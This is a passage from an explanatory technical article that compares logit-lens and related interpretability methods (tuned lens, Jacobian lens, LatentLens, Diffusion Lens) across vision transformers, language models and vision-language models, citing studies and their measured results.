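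One should read the patches at earlier layers as well as the last, because an ordinary classifier discards the last layer's patch outputs. Those outputs are probably still readable because the last layer applies the same weights to every token, and training fits those weights to the class token. Vilas and colleagues (2023) found that the right class emerged earlier in object patches than in background patches, but that both had high identifiability scores in the deeper layers. A map from a middle layer may therefore separate the object from its background better, although predictions from the head are less reliable there.

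## How the results compare with language models

In a language model, the logit lens often gives something close to the final prediction well before the last layer, while in a ViT the correct class usually ranks first only near the end. The two kinds of model predict different things, and training shapes their tokens differently, so a layer in one has no direct counterpart in the other. The difference in timing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that vision models form their predictions later.

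### From first guesses to final words

In 2020, *interpreting GPT* plotted the top-scoring token at each layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 for every position in a passage. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, though some of these phases could be absent. At some point in the middle, the top-scoring token became a "pretty good guess" at the next token, and the remaining layers refined that guess.

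In one of the 2020 post's examples, the input ends at "aut", partway through "autoregressive". An earlier layer ranked "oreceptor" first, as in "autoreceptor", but the model's final prediction was "oregressive". After "model with 175", an earlier layer favoured "million" and the final prediction was a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The post's rank plots track the model's final prediction, so they treat the comma as the target. Most ViT studies track the correct class instead. If a model settles early on a wrong answer, the post's method would count that as an early prediction, while most ViT studies would report that the correct class never reached first place.

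Some of GPT-2's answers also emerge only in late layers. One prompt in the 2020 post contained a sentence about what people mean when they "say plasma", followed by a second sentence that repeated the phrase up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached a high rank only in the last few layers. Even when the same text appeared several times in a row, the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern.

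*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) measured early predictions in four language models using the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the end. With little context, a common word such as "the" is the prediction most likely to be right.

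In the same layers, the plain logit lens instead ranks mostly rare tokens first. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its failure to decode early states, so some of the nonsense seen in 2020 may have come from the lens. To check whether the tuned lens had created the preference for common words, they trained a version in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most frequent prediction in early layers.

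ImageNet has roughly the same number of training images for each class, so an image classifier has no safe default guess like "the" in text. Because ImageNet's classes are mostly objects, nouns are a better comparison than words in general. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words like "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Part of the apparent gap between text and vision may therefore come from including easy words in the average for text.

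The closest parallel to image classification is an experiment in which language models answered questions with fixed options, such as A to D on a multiple-choice test. The models moved the valid options into the top ranks within the first half of their layers and chose among them in the second half. In ViTs, the right class similarly outscores most others early but overtakes the last few late.

Gupta and colleagues also found causal evidence for the language models. They copied the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, Pythia still answered with one of the four letters, but when they copied it at a layer past the transition between the two phases, Pythia answered "positive" or "negative".

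### Why the depths do not line up

The same class identifiability score corresponds to different ranks when the number of possible answers differs. A score of 0.95 puts the right answer at about 50th place among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but at about 2,500th among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. In GPT-2, 50th place would score 0.999. Top-1 accuracy avoids this rescaling, but ranking the right answer first is still harder with 50 times as many alternatives.

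Another difference is that a language model is trained to predict the next token at every position in a text, so its output map has a learned meaning at all of them. In an ordinary ViT classifier, the output map has a learned meaning only at the class token.

Each text position in a language model starts with a word that already narrows down what can follow, whereas a vision transformer's class token starts with no information about the image. The class therefore takes some layers to appear in the token's logit lens readings.

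A GPT-2 token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so each position predicts a different word from different evidence. In a ViT, every patch can attend to every other patch, and the whole image has one label. A grid of patch readings is therefore very different from a row of next-word predictions.

### One measure applied to both

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) avoids some of these problems by measuring when a model's own ranking stops changing, regardless of whether it is correct. It extends the saturation layer to lower places in the ranking, defining the k-th saturation layer as the one after which the answer in k-th place stays the same. The study ran the 48-layer GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and the 24-layer ViT-L/16 on 5,000 images, using only the class token for ViT-L/16.

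In both models, the top-ranked prediction tended to settle first, then the second, and so on down to the fifth. Agreement with a perfect order was moderate, and the 2024 test was strict, since it counted two predictions settling at the same layer as a failure. The study's proposed explanation is that the model settles each rank as a separate task, one after another.

To support this idea, the study trained a simple classifier to tell from a hidden state which of the five places the model was settling. In the 2024 tests, it identified the correct place 91.4% of the time for GPT2-XL and 63.8% for the ViT, against 20% by chance. These figures are not accuracies for predicting the word or the image class. The training data contained each layer equally often in every category, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the layer.

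But a GPT2-XL with random weights showed the ordering too, down to fourth place. The classifier scored 86.1% on it, where chance is 33.3%. So the order can't be something the model learned. A possible explanation is that when many random scores follow a bell curve, the gaps between them are widest at the top. On average, first place leads second by about twice as much as second leads third. Small changes in late layers would then reorder the lower places more easily than they would change first place. This would explain the order, but not by itself the classifier's accuracy.

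The 2024 study also copied hidden states between runs. Each pair of inputs had the same final answer, but one settled on it much earlier, and a state from that run was inserted into the other. If the state came from the saturation layer or later, the top answer usually settled at the layer where it was inserted, in both the ViT and GPT2-XL. States from before saturation almost never had this effect. This fits the idea of a switch between tasks, but the answer may also stay on top simply because the inserted state already ranks it first.

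These results don't show how late in the model a class usually emerges. The study excluded all cases where the top answer settled after 85% of the model's depth (layer 20 in the ViT), so that enough layers remained for the lower-ranked answers to settle. This removed the late decisions that other ViT studies describe. The images also came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, while the ViT's head classified them into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

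### Correcting for changing coordinates

In some language models, the last layer's coordinates clearly don't fit earlier states. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that, on a sample text, the plain lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 of 32, while the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens often returned the input word instead of a plausible next word in more than half the layers.

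The tuned lens changes the state before the usual readout:

TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l·h + b_l)

The vector b_l adds the average contribution of later layers, which the plain lens treats as zero. The matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. Training adjusts both so that the lens's output probabilities match the model's final ones. Because training never uses the correct answers, the tuned lens is less likely than an ordinary probe to learn distinctions that the model doesn't make.

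Belrose and colleagues also measured bias in 2023, by averaging the probability of each token over many texts and comparing the averages with those of the final layer. For the plain lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much lower bias. The same check would work on a ViT. If "bagel" has a high average probability at layer 4 across thousands of varied images, a "bagel" reading at that layer is weak evidence about the content of any one image.

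The tuned lens that Joseph suggested for ViTs in 2024 would differ less from a linear probe than it does in a language model. For GPT2-XL, the tuned lens's translation matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while a probe's new output map has about 80 million. For a ViT-Base with 1,000 classes, the figures are roughly 590,000 and 768,000. The main remaining difference would be that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own answer, while a probe is trained to match the correct label.

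A closer match to the final output isn't always desirable. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* argued in 2024 that the tuned lens could hide changes lower in the ranking, because it pulls every layer towards the final output.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take another approach, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in each entry of one vector affects each entry of another. Here it links a state at layer l to the states after the last layer:

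J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

lens(h_l) = softmax(W·norm(J_l·h_l))

E is the average over 1,000 prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. W is the output map. If J_l were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be the plain logit lens.

The Jacobian lens shows which words a state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, so it can show words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done". Even with this correction, the readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

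An independent test on two small versions of GPT-2 did not reproduce the advantage. The Jacobian lens was worse than the plain lens at recovering the model's next word at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. It was also worse at predicting the next few words. The test averaged over 30 prompts at first and 150 later, far fewer than the original 1,000. Belrose and colleagues noted in 2023 that the plain lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, so a correction has less to fix. The result is a good reason to compare any new lens with the plain one, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

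For a ViT, one would have to choose which token's final state to use. Measuring the average effect of patch tokens on the final class token would show what they contribute to the model's prediction through the remaining layers. The class they contribute to could be very different from the one their own vectors resemble.

### Image tokens inside language models

In a common design for vision-language models, a ViT turns the image into patch vectors, and a small network converts them into tokens for a language model. The logit lens can then give a word for each image token at each layer of the language model.

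In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested how often such words make sense. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the marked part of the image or the wider scene, and agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of cases. Averaged over layers and 15 models, the logit lens gave a fitting word for 24% of image tokens. In the nine models that the researchers assembled themselves, the share was below 25% in early layers. It rose to 60–80% in the late layers of those built on the language model OLMo.

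Their own method, LatentLens, compares an image token with the hidden states of words in about three million captions instead of using the output map. It returns the closest matches, which can come from any of several layers. This raised the average to 68%. In the nine assembled models, most image tokens were readable at every layer, including the first. Image tokens at the input most resembled text states from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16. The late rise under the logit lens therefore mostly reflects when the output map can decode the tokens. It doesn't measure when recognition happens, because the ViT has processed the image before the language model's first layer.

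The tuned lens didn't solve the problem. Krojer and colleagues fitted it to image tokens in four of the models and measured the share of readable tokens, averaged over layers:

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
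| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

The best gain was 1.8 points, and the other three models got worse. The training target may be the reason. A tuned lens learns to reproduce the last layer's output, but these models learn only from the words of the caption, so nothing requires the last layer to produce a sensible word at an image token. Patch tokens in an ordinary ViT classifier have the same problem. A tuned lens is therefore a safer choice for the class token than for a patch map.

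When applied to a next-word predictor, the logit lens can also return a likely next word instead of what the token represents. In an image containing the written word "couch", it gave "potato", a likely continuation, at a token where LatentLens gave "couch". An ImageNet head can be wrong about a patch, but it doesn't make this kind of error because it predicts image classes, not the next word.

The depth at which objects become readable also varies within a single model, so a single "layer of emergence" can hide large differences between concepts. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from LLaVA-1.6-7B. Image tokens on a hat and a bowl gave the right word in the earliest layers, but tokens on a plate were uninformative until the middle layers, when they began to give "plate", "white" and "round". Over a larger set of images, evidence for objects grew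 gradually in LLaVA but rose sharply near the end in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Qwen, evidence for materials such as wood was already strong in early layers.

A vision-language model can answer wrongly even when its image tokens contain the evidence for the right answer, just as ViT patches can hold the correct class when the classifier gets the image wrong. Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA and Qwen about the colour, material and shape of objects, and estimate that the image tokens held the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Increasing attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probe found this evidence, and 12% of those where it didn't. The difference suggests that the probe detects information the model can use.

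### Pictures instead of labels

*Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025), which Joseph co-wrote, argues that class labels are too limited to describe what a ViT represents. Researchers could train many probes for other features, such as colour or position, but they would have to choose those features in advance.

The study instead used Diffusion Lens, a method that other researchers developed in 2024 for the text encoders of image generators. It passes an intermediate state through the encoder's final normalisation and gives the result to the generator, which produces a picture. With a 48-layer CLIP image encoder, the pictures began to resemble the input at around layer 30, whereas in the 2024 work on text encoders they were meaningful from layer 0.

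Here too, recognizable content seems to emerge later in the vision model than in language models, and the study suggests this is likely because images differ from text. However, the study used only eight ImageNet images. The generator is also designed for states from the end of the encoder, as a classification head is, so a blurred or unrelated picture from layer 20 may mean that the generator can't decode that layer's coordinates. The generator can also add details, so even a convincing picture may include some that weren't in the state.
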